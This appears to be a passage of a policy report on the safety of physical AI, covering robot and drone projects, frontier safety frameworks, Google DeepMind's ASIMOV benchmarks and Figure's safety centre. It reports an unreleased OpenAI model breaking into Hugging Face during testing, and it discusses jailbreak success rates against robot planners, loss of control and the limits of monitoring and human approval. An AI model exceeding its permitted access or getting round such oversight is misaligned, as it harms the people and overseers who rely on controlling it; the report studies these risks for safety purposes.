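In a later project, Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, 15 models from three developers tried to write software that would let a drone find and follow a person in an office. Claude Fable 5, the best of them, matched or beat the reference software on four of the five component tasks in at least one of ten simulated runs, but on average it did so on only three. In a real flight, it steered the drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. The tests used one floor plan and slow flight, so they are weak evidence of performance outdoors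 or in crowds. Anthropic and Andon Labs expect that, as reliability improves, users will come under pressure to treat human oversight as a cost.

### Anthropic's hardware standard

In August 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to operate laboratory and factory equipment. Forlini calls it the company's first move into physical AI, although the robot-dog experiments came earlier. The standard gives each device a driver with simple commands such as "read" and "write". Users can describe the machine in ordinary language, including details missing from the code, such as the weight of an arm. The driver turns this description into a reference file for the agent that lists the device's capabilities and safety limits. For a robot arm, the limits can cover speed and angles, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard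 for Claude*.

The limits have the advantage of applying to commands from any language model. The standard works with models from any developer, so a customer could try another model if Claude refused. An agent can also write a script that operates the equipment without further reasoning. In one test, Claude worked out how to align a laser and then saved the procedure as a single command. Saving a procedure this way makes routine work faster, but the model is no longer monitoring for changes.

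Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to explain to Claude that foam in the samples was causing errors it had mistaken for software bugs. The early partners include the robot-arm makers Universal Robots and Doosan Robotics, and Amazon Web Services is adding support to its own robotics software.

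The main announcements differ in how much they include about safety:

| Date | Announcement | Accompanying statement on safety |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic's Project Fetch | A call to monitor models' skill with robots and other hardware |
| July 2026 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 | A section on safety, a new benchmark and a separate technical report |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard | Device limits, planned safety tests with partners and a physical safety roadmap in preparation |
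| September 2026 | Anthropic's biology laboratory, where it is exploring robots under Claude's direction | A commitment to human oversight |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's humanoid | None in Altman's remarks as relayed by the press |

The entry for the laboratory comes from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Launches In-House Biology Lab To Accelerate AI-Led Drug Discovery*. The entry for OpenAI comes from *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026), which quotes Altman on the robot's shape, its "brain" and the timetable. OpenAI has not shown a robot yet, so it still has time to publish a safety plan before anyone outside the company uses one. Anthropic has less time because partners are already connecting equipment while it writes its roadmap. Anthropic now chooses who may join the preview, but it will lose that control when it makes the standard open source, which is also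 when it plans to publish its guidance on safe use.

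## What frontier safety frameworks say about robots

A safety statement issued with a product launch applies only to that product. Developers make their broader commitments in their frontier safety frameworks. A developer that expected very serious harm from robots would probably cover robots in its framework.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all worked with robots, and all three publish safety frameworks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, contains the company's own rules, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets new legal duties. When OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's *Responsible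 Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Other developers, including Meta, have their own frameworks, and findings about these three companies may not apply to those developers.

### How a capability threshold works

Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches this level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

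Before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, Google tests how close the model is to each critical level. It sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each level so that a later version does not pass the level unnoticed between rounds of testing. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google prepares a response plan. Most plans combine protection against theft of the model with measures against misuse, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and verifying users. Before releasing a model at a critical level, Google also requires a governance body to accept a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" for harms that are significant but not severe.

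OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs safeguards before deployment. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. On 1 September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools and access the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

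OpenAI had already begun to suspect this in August, the month after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company paused some training for about two weeks and required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% extra computing. OpenAI also announced it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems the company was building.

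Capability thresholds are based on the assumption that a model becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. This is reasonable for a model that might help someone design a virus, but it suits robots less well, and it is hard to name a level of skill at which a robot becomes dangerous. The chess robot that broke a boy's finger in Moscow could do little except move pieces, and a more capable one might have recognised his hand. Better robots will also do heavier work and enter more homes, so total harm could rise even as each robot becomes safer.

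### Robots in the four documents

Google's framework does not mention robots, and neither do OpenAI's two frameworks. OpenAI uses the word "physical" only for the obstacles to building a nuclear weapon and for the security of its data centres. Anthropic's framework mentions robotics as a field of research that AI might speed up.

| Framework | Risks it covers | Robots by name | A route to physical action |
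|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | None | Help with carrying out an attack with such weapons |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | None | A model connected to equipment that produces a biological threat |
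| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | None | Autonomous conduct that would be murder or assault if a person did it |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research | Robotics, as a field that AI could automate | Rapid progress in robotics that upsets the balance of power |

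Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers AI that could replace or dramatically accelerate large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. The concern is that robotics might advance too quickly for governments to adjust, not that a household robot might injure its owner. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, which it considers easier to assess. A model could therefore become very good at designing or programming robots without these tests measuring the change directly. Claude's progress in Project Fetch suggests that this is a real possibility.

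The frameworks also differ in which models they cover. Google defines a frontier model partly by general abilities that approach or exceed those of its other models. A VLA that folds laundry well but reasons poorly might never qualify, although the larger model that plans for it could. Google may also check non-frontier models for important changes in ability. One factor it considers is modality, the kinds of input and output a model handles, so it could check a model because it outputs movements.

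OpenAI's rules cover any significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, such as fine-tuning it or releasing its weights, but only if the change gives the model a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. Putting a model into a humanoid would arguably be a significant change, but the thresholds concern weapons, hacking and self-improvement. OpenAI could therefore follow its procedure faithfully for the humanoid it is building without assessing whether the robot might crush someone.

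### Laboratory equipment, hacking and loss of control

OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology describes physical action most explicitly. A model reaches it if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as a novel pathogen, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. To meet the second condition, the model would have to operate laboratory machines, read the results and correct its own mistakes. Such a model would be embodied AI under the definition in *Physical AI*, even if none of the machines looked like a robot.

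OpenAI considers this ability serious enough to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, so it recognises control of machinery as a dangerous capability in one setting. But the threshold depends on what the machinery produces, so it would not cover the same model driving a laboratory arm into a technician.

Anthropic's comparable threshold concerns expertise, specifically whether a well-resourced team could use a model in place of one of the few hundred specialists who could otherwise guide the development of a novel chemical or biological weapon. It does not address whether a model could control the equipment and so remove the need for skilled technicians, though Anthropic's own Model Hardware Standard makes such control more practical.

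Cybersecurity provisions are also relevant to robots. OpenAI justifies its Critical cybersecurity threshold partly by the danger that a single actor could hack military or industrial systems. Someone who took over a fleet of robots could use them to injure people, and a model with Astra's abilities might help with the takeover. The threshold would apply to the model that found the security flaw but would place no requirements on the model inside the robots, which might follow the attacker's commands as readily as its owner's.

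The broadest wording that could cover robots is in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, so it could cover a robot that shoved someone out of a room to keep the room tidy. However, OpenAI's scale for measuring this risk describes abilities that matter mainly in software, such as completing long coding projects, deceiving evaluators and hiding intentions from anyone monitoring the model's written reasoning. A robot can hit someone without these abilities. OpenAI calls most of the scale exploratory, so it may change.

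OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists several claims that could show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm, and connecting the model to a robot also weakens some of them. One is that the model has no access to output channels through which it could cause such harm, but a robot arm is such a channel. Another is that people or other AI systems oversee the model's actions, for example by requiring human approval. A person can approve an instruction such as "clear the table", but π0 can produce 50 movements a second, which is too many for a person to approve individually.

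The new monitoring Constantin describes is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. That may be quick enough to interrupt a hacking campaign, but a robot working at π0's top speed would have made 90,000 movements by then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company relies heavily on sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments, during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. As a model gets wider access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. The safety of a robot in someone's home would depend almost entirely on them and on any limits its maker had built into the hardware.

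### One fault shared by 100,000 robots

OpenAI has published the tests that a risk must pass before the company tracks it closely, so anyone can apply them to a robot. OpenAI requires all five of the following:

- *Plausible:* someone can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- *Measurable:* evaluations can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
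- *Severe:* the harm could reach the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- *Net new:* the outcome was not achievable at the same scale or cost, or by the same people, with tools such as those available in 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable:* people feel the severe harm immediately once the outcome occurs, or no feasible remedy can prevent it.

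Suppose that a company has sold 100,000 household robots that all run the same model, and that it sends them an update with a fault. The robots no longer recognise a person who is kneeling, and they move as if the space were empty. If each robot has a 1% chance of killing someone before the company corrects the fault, the expected number of deaths is

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000.

Both inputs are invented to test the criteria and are not forecasts. The 1% figure is very high for a machine that people would allow in their homes, and a light robot with weak motors might be unable to kill anyone.

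| Criterion | Applied to the fleet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | One update can put the same fault in every robot | Passes |
| Measurable | Engineers can test for the fault, but it is not a capability | Fails as written |
| Severe | 1,000 deaths, plus an unknown number of grave injuries | Borderline |
| Net new | Shared software faults existed in 2021, but fleets of household robots run by foundation models did not | Depends on how one describes the outcome |
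| Instantaneous or irremediable | The deaths could come within hours or over a year | Depends on the speed |

A thousand deaths fall just short of "thousands". If the robots' accidents are independent once the fault is present, chance will usually move the total by no more than about 60, so reaching 2,000 deaths would take a fleet twice as large or a fault twice as deadly. But grave injuries also count, and a fault that killed 1,000 people would probably gravely injure many others, so the fleet could well meet the threshold that way. It is much less likely to meet the threshold for economic damage, since $200 billion would require $2 million in damage per robot.

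The fault fails the measurability test mainly because of how OpenAI words the test. The company wants evaluations of what a model can do, and this fault is something the model fails to do. A robot could improve on every test of skill and still not see the person on the floor. Engineers can measure such failures if they think to test for them, but anticipating them is difficult. If a robot failed in 1% of encounters with a kneeling person, it would have only about a 5% chance of completing 300 such encounters without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

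Whether the harm is new depends on how narrowly it is described. Carmakers were already sending software updates to large numbers of vehicles in 2021, so a shared defect that kills many people was possible without frontier AI. But a shared error of judgement in machines that take spoken orders and move freely around people's homes was not possible without it. OpenAI's wording allows an outcome to count as new if its scale or cost is new.

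In practice, how quickly the deaths occur matters most. If the 1,000 deaths were spread evenly over a year, fewer than three people would die each day, and stopping the fleet after a week would limit the total to about 19. The harm would then be neither immediate nor beyond remedy. But if every robot installed the update overnight and met a kneeling person the next morning, most of the deaths might occur before anyone saw a pattern. An internet connection lets the company stop every robot at once, but it also lets a fault reach the whole fleet at once. Robots that run offline would receive the update more slowly but would be harder to stop.

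The fleet fault therefore would not qualify as a tracked category under the current wording. But OpenAI also has a list of "research categories", including nuclear and radiological threats, for abilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It promises to study these threats, work on evaluations and share summaries of what it finds where feasible. Large fleets controlled by a single model would fit on this list without any change to the five criteria, though OpenAI would have to define the category as an ability, such as working unsupervised around people with enough force to injure them.

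In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, arguing that it did not meet the criteria and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that parts of the problem needed a response from society, but did not think this let OpenAI "off the hook". The same objection would apply if a developer left robot fleets entirely to product-safety law.

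### The lower bar in California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers "systemic risks". OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both, and the framework uses "systemic" for both kinds of risk. Its definition includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

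The imagined fleet would cause 20 times that many deaths. One death per 2,000 robots would be enough to reach 50, and an average of $10,000 in damage per robot would reach $1 billion. Much would depend on what counts as a single incident. A regulator might treat one faulty update as one incident, while the manufacturer would have good reason to argue that it had caused a thousand separate accidents.

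OpenAI's framework currently addresses only four categories of harm, so even a large harm can fall outside it. The fleet fault is not a cyberattack, a weapon or an attempt at manipulation, which leaves loss of control. If the company could not shut the robots down, the fault might qualify. Otherwise it would have to resemble murder, assault, extortion or theft, and a robot's failure to see someone is closer to negligent driving than to murder. The case for coverage is stronger for the robot that shoves people to keep a room tidy, but weaker for one that blocks a fire exit because its owner told it to, since that robot is carrying out someone else's plan.

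The European concept of systemic risk covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, not only deaths. It could in principle include a dangerous fleet of robots. However, OpenAI uses the same four categories to comply with the code.

These legal duties also apply only to certain models. OpenAI notes that the newer document, unlike its Preparedness Framework, depends on legal thresholds for computing power. A VLA as small as π0, which has 3.3 billion parameters, would very probably fall below them. If a robot combines a large planner with a small movement model, the law might therefore cover only the planner.

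Anthropic's main policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It does not use the legal definition from SB 53, which the company deals with in separate documents. The fleet fault would be a terrible accident but would fall far short of the policy's standard.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Because legislators started from material that the companies had already written, the similarity between the laws and the frameworks is not independent support for the choice of risks.

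### Whether the frameworks should cover robots

There is a good argument for leaving robots out. A framework that covered every harm would give readers little idea of what matters most, and a company has only so many evaluators. OpenAI says it set a high bar for inclusion so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Unlike a pathogen, which can keep spreading after its source is shut down, a robot stops when its battery runs out. Robot accidents are also visible, so manufacturers and regulators have a chance to act after the first few.

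Developers can also make rules for robots outside their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind has separate safeguards for its robot models. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that changes to Anthropic's usage policy that take effect in November 2026 require a qualified person to watch the autonomous actions of agents that use the Model Hardware Standard and stop them if necessary. For a single laboratory arm, that rule is probably more useful than another capability threshold. However, one person cannot watch 100,000 robots, and the rule makes the customer responsible for supervision.

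The argument is weaker for harms that grow with deployment. If each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone during its working life, a fleet of 1,000 would cause an expected 0.1 deaths, and a fleet of a million would cause 100. The model is the same in both fleets, so a threshold based on its abilities would give the same result for both. Google does consider the scale of a deployment, but mainly when it judges the remaining risk of a model that has already reached one of the framework's levels. If a model is below every level, Google regards its risk as acceptable for the purposes of the framework, however many copies are in use.

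A threshold can also depend on how a system is used. Anthropic heads its list "capability or usage threshold", and its entry on misaligned AI depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and how much access they give it. That entry covers sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, which is far removed from a household accident. But a developer could use the same approach for robots by requiring a new assessment when one model controls more than a set number of machines strong enough to kill.

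Ordinary robot accidents can reasonably be left to product-safety rules, under which each manufacturer answers for its own machines. There is a stronger case for frontier safety frameworks to cover faults shared by many robots, because the danger comes from running one model in all of them, and the model's developer may be the only company that knows how many there are. Developers would need to decide in advance how large a fleet can grow before someone has to examine the risk again, but they would not need to treat a robot fleet as equal to a pandemic.

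## Google DeepMind's safety work on robots

Google's Frontier Safety Framework does not cover robots, but Google DeepMind runs a separate safety programme for them and has published more about it than other frontier developers have about theirs. The programme combines layers of safeguards, written rules called constitutions, and a series of tests called ASIMOV. Most published results measure how well models answer questions about danger, and far fewer measure what robots do near people.

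### Three layers and a mug of hot tea

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes line up. The company groups its safeguards into semantic, physical and operational layers. They might be needed, for example, when a toddler runs up to a household robot and reaches for the mug of hot tea it is carrying.

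The semantic layer covers decision safety. For example, the model would have to work out that a mug is hot and put it out of a child's reach instead of handing it over. The physical layer covers action safety. Limits on speed and force could keep the robot's arm from hitting the child hard, but would not prevent a burn from the mug.

Operational safety covers the rules for a particular robot in a particular place. In Google DeepMind's benchmarks, these rules include limits on how much a robot can lift, where it may move and which objects it may handle. A rule against carrying hot drinks out of the kitchen might have prevented the encounter.

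Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of the three layers missed one accident in ten (an invented rate), independently of the others, all three together would miss only one in 1,000. But the same model may have to detect the toddler, apply the household's rules and decide when to stop. If it doesn't detect the toddler, all of those safeguards fail at once, and the combined miss rate could stay close to one in ten. A force limit built into the motor controller would still work, but it would not prevent the tea from spilling.

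### From AutoRT to generated constitutions

AutoRT, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, used a language model to direct robots. The model checked its own choices against a "robot constitution", a list of plain-language rules about safety and what the robot's body could do. People wrote the rules, so the list covered only the dangers they had thought of.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues generated rules from data instead. They started with ordinary scenes from homes and offices, filmed by robots and by people wearing head-mounted cameras. A vision-language model proposed a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules to prevent the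 bad ones. For example, a chainsaw on a table led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

This process produces too many rules, and many of them overlap. The best method for combining them added rules to the constitution one at a time, and only if a rule was not already covered and created no ethical conflict. A language model could then amend the rules by inventing a case in which a rule gave the wrong result, rewriting the rule to handle that case, and repeating until it found no more. For instance, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being, which could rule out life-saving surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

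Amending one generated constitution raised its agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%, a higher rate than with the hand-written constitutions or with no constitution.

Sermanet and colleagues give two reasons for providing these rules to a model even if it has the common sense to write them itself. Smaller models, which robots often need for speed, may lack that common sense, and people can read and edit a written constitution. They also simulated a compromised model by telling it to treat good as bad while still obeying its constitution. Long, specific constitutions held up better than short ones, which leave more to the model's own judgement.

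A constitution of this kind is text at the start of a prompt. It can influence a planner that reads instructions and judges proposed actions, but it does not directly limit how a VLA moves the arm. Sermanet and colleagues therefore propose an independent "safety brain" that would check every instruction before it reached the robot's controls. They built only some secondary checks against the constitution, and they say the constitutions are for research, not deployment. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) cites the method as an example of the research behind its robot safeguards. The citation does not establish that any robot runs on such a constitution.

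### The first ASIMOV benchmark

Sermanet and colleagues used the same process to produce the questions for the first ASIMOV benchmark, in March 2025. Besides the altered images, they used ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction, and injury reports from a US surveillance system that samples about 100 hospital emergency departments. A language model turned injury cases from 2023 into short scenarios with safe and unsafe actions. In one, a school custodian who has just mopped a hallway can either put out "Wet Floor" signs or leave without doing so. The model being tested decides whether each instruction is undesirable, and its score is the share of answers that match human judgements.

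The full collection has more than 2.9 million instructions, but nearly all are training data. The validation set has 2,273 instructions, and there are only 1,140 human labels in total. Sermanet and colleagues also found that a model could often answer the generated image questions without the image. They added 59 scenes by hand where the answer depends on the image. For example, whether "Place finger under this" is harmless depends on what "this" is.

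### Injury records, videos and payload limits

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) replaced this with ASIMOV-2.0, a smaller and more carefully labelled set. Five people rated each text scenario and video, and the researchers discarded items on which the raters disagreed too much. The text and videos again draw on the hospital records. The images test whether a model respects a particular robot's limits, which the researchers based on standards for industrial robots.

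| Part of ASIMOV-2.0 | Items | What the model has to do | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury (text) | 319 | Pick the likeliest injury and its severity, then judge how a proposed action changes the danger | The three leading models averaged 92.3% on the type of injury; top scores were 74% on the action's effect and 66% on the severity that remained |
| Video | 287 | Recognise the danger and give the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury | Accuracy at recognising risks fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5 compared with text; Gemini 2.5 Pro's timing was off by 0.75 seconds on average |
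| Constraints (images) | 164 | Point only to objects that the robot can handle within its stated limits | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were much better at naming a danger than at judging how an action would affect it, though the second skill is more useful for a robot. The 66% score is still well above the 34% a model would have got by answering "severe" every time.

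The timing result is harder to interpret. A mug that falls off a 75-centimetre table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so an error of 0.75 seconds could make an intervention useless. But part of the model's error may reflect uncertainty about the right answer, because the researchers kept videos in which the human raters' answers had a standard deviation of up to one second.

The constraint test produced the worst results. A typical prompt states that a robot can carry 10 kg in each arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and cannot lift anything heavier. The model must then estimate the objects' weights from a picture. Models made the most errors on limits involving the gripper's shape and type. Because the test has only 164 images, the lowest error rate, 38.6%, has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Even the low end of that range would be far too high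 for a robot that picks up heavy things near people.

Jindal and colleagues reduced violations by training Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, an earlier planner, on 200 further examples. The model learned to list every object in the image, mark whether each one met the constraint, and only then answer. A second stage of training penalised any answer that pointed to a forbidden object. The trained model had a lower violation rate than any of the major models, and its reasoning was about half as long as before. However, the training examples were generated in the same way as the test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real kitchens. The scoring also counts only violations, so a model could score perfectly by pointing to nothing.

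Smaller models generally did worse. GPT-5-mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at identifying the type of injury. This is a problem for robots, which may need a model small enough to run on board and react quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less accuracy on video than its competitors did. It may be better at video, or it may have benefited from familiarity with Google's generated images, since Google's own tools generated the scenarios, images and videos. A test on real footage would show whether familiarity contributed.

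### Testing the planner

Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. The benchmark comes closer to what the system's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, does when it directs the VLA. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, it tests whether a planner can enforce safety constraints, monitor its surroundings, judge whether a task is physically possible and ask a person for clarification. In the tea example, the planner would have to refuse to start the handover, or ask which cup to bring if the order was unclear. ASIMOV-2.0 had removed the ambiguous cases in which asking would matter most.

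Parada's launch post and the ER 2 model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) give no size or scores for ASIMOV-Agentic and refer readers to a separate safety technical report. The model card also reports that the planner follows Google's rules on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash does. Those rules cover what a model writes or shows, so compliance with them is little help in judging a robot's movements.

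In November, Google DeepMind released another test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5. It consists of disguised unsafe orders. Press accounts of the results differ. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays Ars Technica, reports 1,500 prompts and a safety rate of 98.8% with the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon and 73.5% with ER 2. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) gives 99.5% and 82%, and notes that nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

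On either account, the failure rate fell more than twentyfold. But a fixed list of prompts doesn't measure what a persistent attacker could do. If each new attempt had an independent 1.2% chance of success, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 58 attempts. At 0.5%, the attacker would need 139 attempts. Someone with a robot at home could try that many in an afternoon, unless the developer noticed and cut off access.

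### From answers to actions

A benchmark gives the model a preselected scene and a question about the danger, often with a list of possible answers. A robot has to notice a toddler while it is handling tea, decide what to do in time and move accordingly. Even if the planner decides correctly, the vision-language-action (VLA) model may carry out the decision badly. Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones. A model that can't tell which objects are too heavy for a robot's arm is a poor choice to control it, but being able to tell doesn't guarantee that the robot won't drop something on someone's foot.

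*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, makes a similar criticism of ASIMOV-Agentic. It calls the benchmark "necessary but insufficient" because testing a model does not certify the whole system or settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site. The paper promotes its own scheme to fill those gaps, but the distinction is sound, since the same planner could be acceptable in a light robot that sorts laundry and dangerous in a strong one that works in a nursery.

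Google reports that, in a hardware demonstration, ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. This is more relevant to household safety than any score on written questions, but a successful demonstration does not show how often the stop would fail. A short test could miss a rare failure, as with the kneeling person in the fleet example. To show with 95% confidence that the stop fails less than once in 1,000 approaches, people would have to approach the robot about 3,000 times without a single failure, in varied lighting and clothing and from different directions.

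Google DeepMind acknowledges this gap. On a version of its safety page that describes the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, it says that the models are designed to stop when people enter their operating area, but that the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Engineers call a function safety-rated when they have shown, under a recognised standard, that it fails rarely enough for its purpose. Parada describes stopping for people as a key requirement of the standards for robots that work alongside humans, but a robot can have this feature without meeting their reliability requirements. Jindal and colleagues present such standards as achievable for AI systems once researchers have closed the gaps found by their benchmark.

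On its page, the company also tells prospective users that it has not tested the models on every make of robot and that they are responsible for using the models safely. Customers are therefore partly responsible for the physical and operational layers, even though they may know much less than Google DeepMind about how the models fail.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 reviews its reasoning as it works and changes course to avoid hazards. Infobae reports that its safe task completion rose by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. The size of the improvement is hard to judge without the starting rates, since a relative rise of 43% could mean going from 20% to 29% or from 60% to 86%. According to UA.News, the model runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay before the robot responds. An emergency stop that depended on that connection would be slower than one on the robot itself, and would fail if the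 connection dropped.

The same release included a trial in two Mercedes-Benz factories, where a humanoid robot sorted car parts with a 96% success rate. That figure measures whether the parts ended up in the right trays, and a robot could achieve it while moving dangerously close to workers. In a more direct test of safety by the evaluation company Robocurve, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to stab a baby doll but put a can on a lit burner, according to Mehr News' *روبات جدید گوگل آسیب نرساندن به کودکان را میآموزد*.

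### The people involved and the power to block a release

The core group seems to be small. Nine people wrote the two ASIMOV papers, and four of them (Anirudha Majumdar, Dmitry Kalashnikov, Pierre Sermanet and Vikas Sindhwani) worked on both. Six of the nine are also among the more than 200 people whom Parada credits for Gemini Robotics 2, and others on that list may also work on safety without having written either paper. So some of the people who develop the safety tests also help to build the product. They are likely to understand its weaknesses well, but they are not independent judges of it.

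Sindhwani, the team's leader, has said that moving AI from screens into physical action escalates the risks profoundly, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*. Google's framework leaves out robots, which might suggest less concern than he has expressed.

Parada also thanks the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal review group, for its contribution to Gemini Robotics 2, but does not explain what the council decided. According to Google's *Progress Report*, a different body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, approves model releases. A third group, the AGI Futures Council, consists of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members and advises on long-term risks.

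The forum that approves releases could presumably block a robot model over a bad safety result. But Google's description of the review process includes no minimum ASIMOV score. The reviewers would have to decide which results are bad enough to block a release, and outsiders could not tell whether they had applied the same standard to the next model.

For example, Google opened the ER 2 planner to outside developers in July but did not publish the jailbreak benchmark until November. Press accounts of ER 2's failure rate on that benchmark range from 18% to 26.5%. The benchmark could not have affected the decision to open ER 2 to developers unless reviewers already had a version of it in July. Google DeepMind has been more cautious with its VLAs, and offers Gemini Robotics 2.5 only to robotics partners. It could make the benchmarks matter more by announcing, before the next release, which scores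 would prevent it from offering a model beyond those partners.

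## Safety teams and disclosures at Tesla, Figure and other robot makers

Google DeepMind tests whether its models recognise danger, but it leaves much of a robot's safety to whoever builds or operates it. Outsiders can compare robot makers by whether each company names a safety team, publishes a hazard analysis or test result, holds a certificate from an outside body, reports incidents, and examines the model's decisions as well as the robot's movements.

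A company may test its robots thoroughly and keep the results private, or it may announce a safety programme and then neglect it, so outsiders can't easily tell from its publications how much safety work it does. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, for example, announced a safety centre in January 2025, and by the end of that year the centre's leader was suing the company.

### Figure's safety centre

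Figure announced its Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety along with a plan to ship 100,000 robots in four years, according to Robotics 24/7's *Figure AI intends to ship 100,000 humanoids by 2029*. Robert Gruendel, a safety engineer who had worked at Amazon, was to lead the Center. It would test stability, detection of people and navigation, according to Digital Watch's *Figure AI tackles workplace safety for robots*.

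Gruendel also announced a plan with an independent laboratory to certify the robot's battery, electrical system and "functional safety control system" to industrial standards. The functional safety control system protects people, for example by stopping the robot. Kowatek's *Figure AI details plan to improve humanoid robot safety in the workplace* quotes him as saying that the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, recognised the laboratory.

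*Figure* (Zou, Parikh and Segal, 2025), a research report for investors, describes further measures that Gruendel had outlined, including duplicate torque sensors, active steps to reduce harm from falls, and certified systems for overriding the robot. Gruendel also sat on American and international standards committees. By the spring of 2025, the company could therefore point to a safety team with an experienced leader and a plan for outside certification. The measures and the plan were statements of intent and included no test results.

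The plan mostly concerned action safety. Figure's own VLA, Helix, pairs a slow reasoning model that runs seven to nine times a second with a faster one that issues 200 commands a second. None of the Center's announced tests addressed the slower model's decisions.

### Gruendel's allegations

Gruendel sued Figure on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint at length. The complaint is Gruendel's account, and Figure disputes it.

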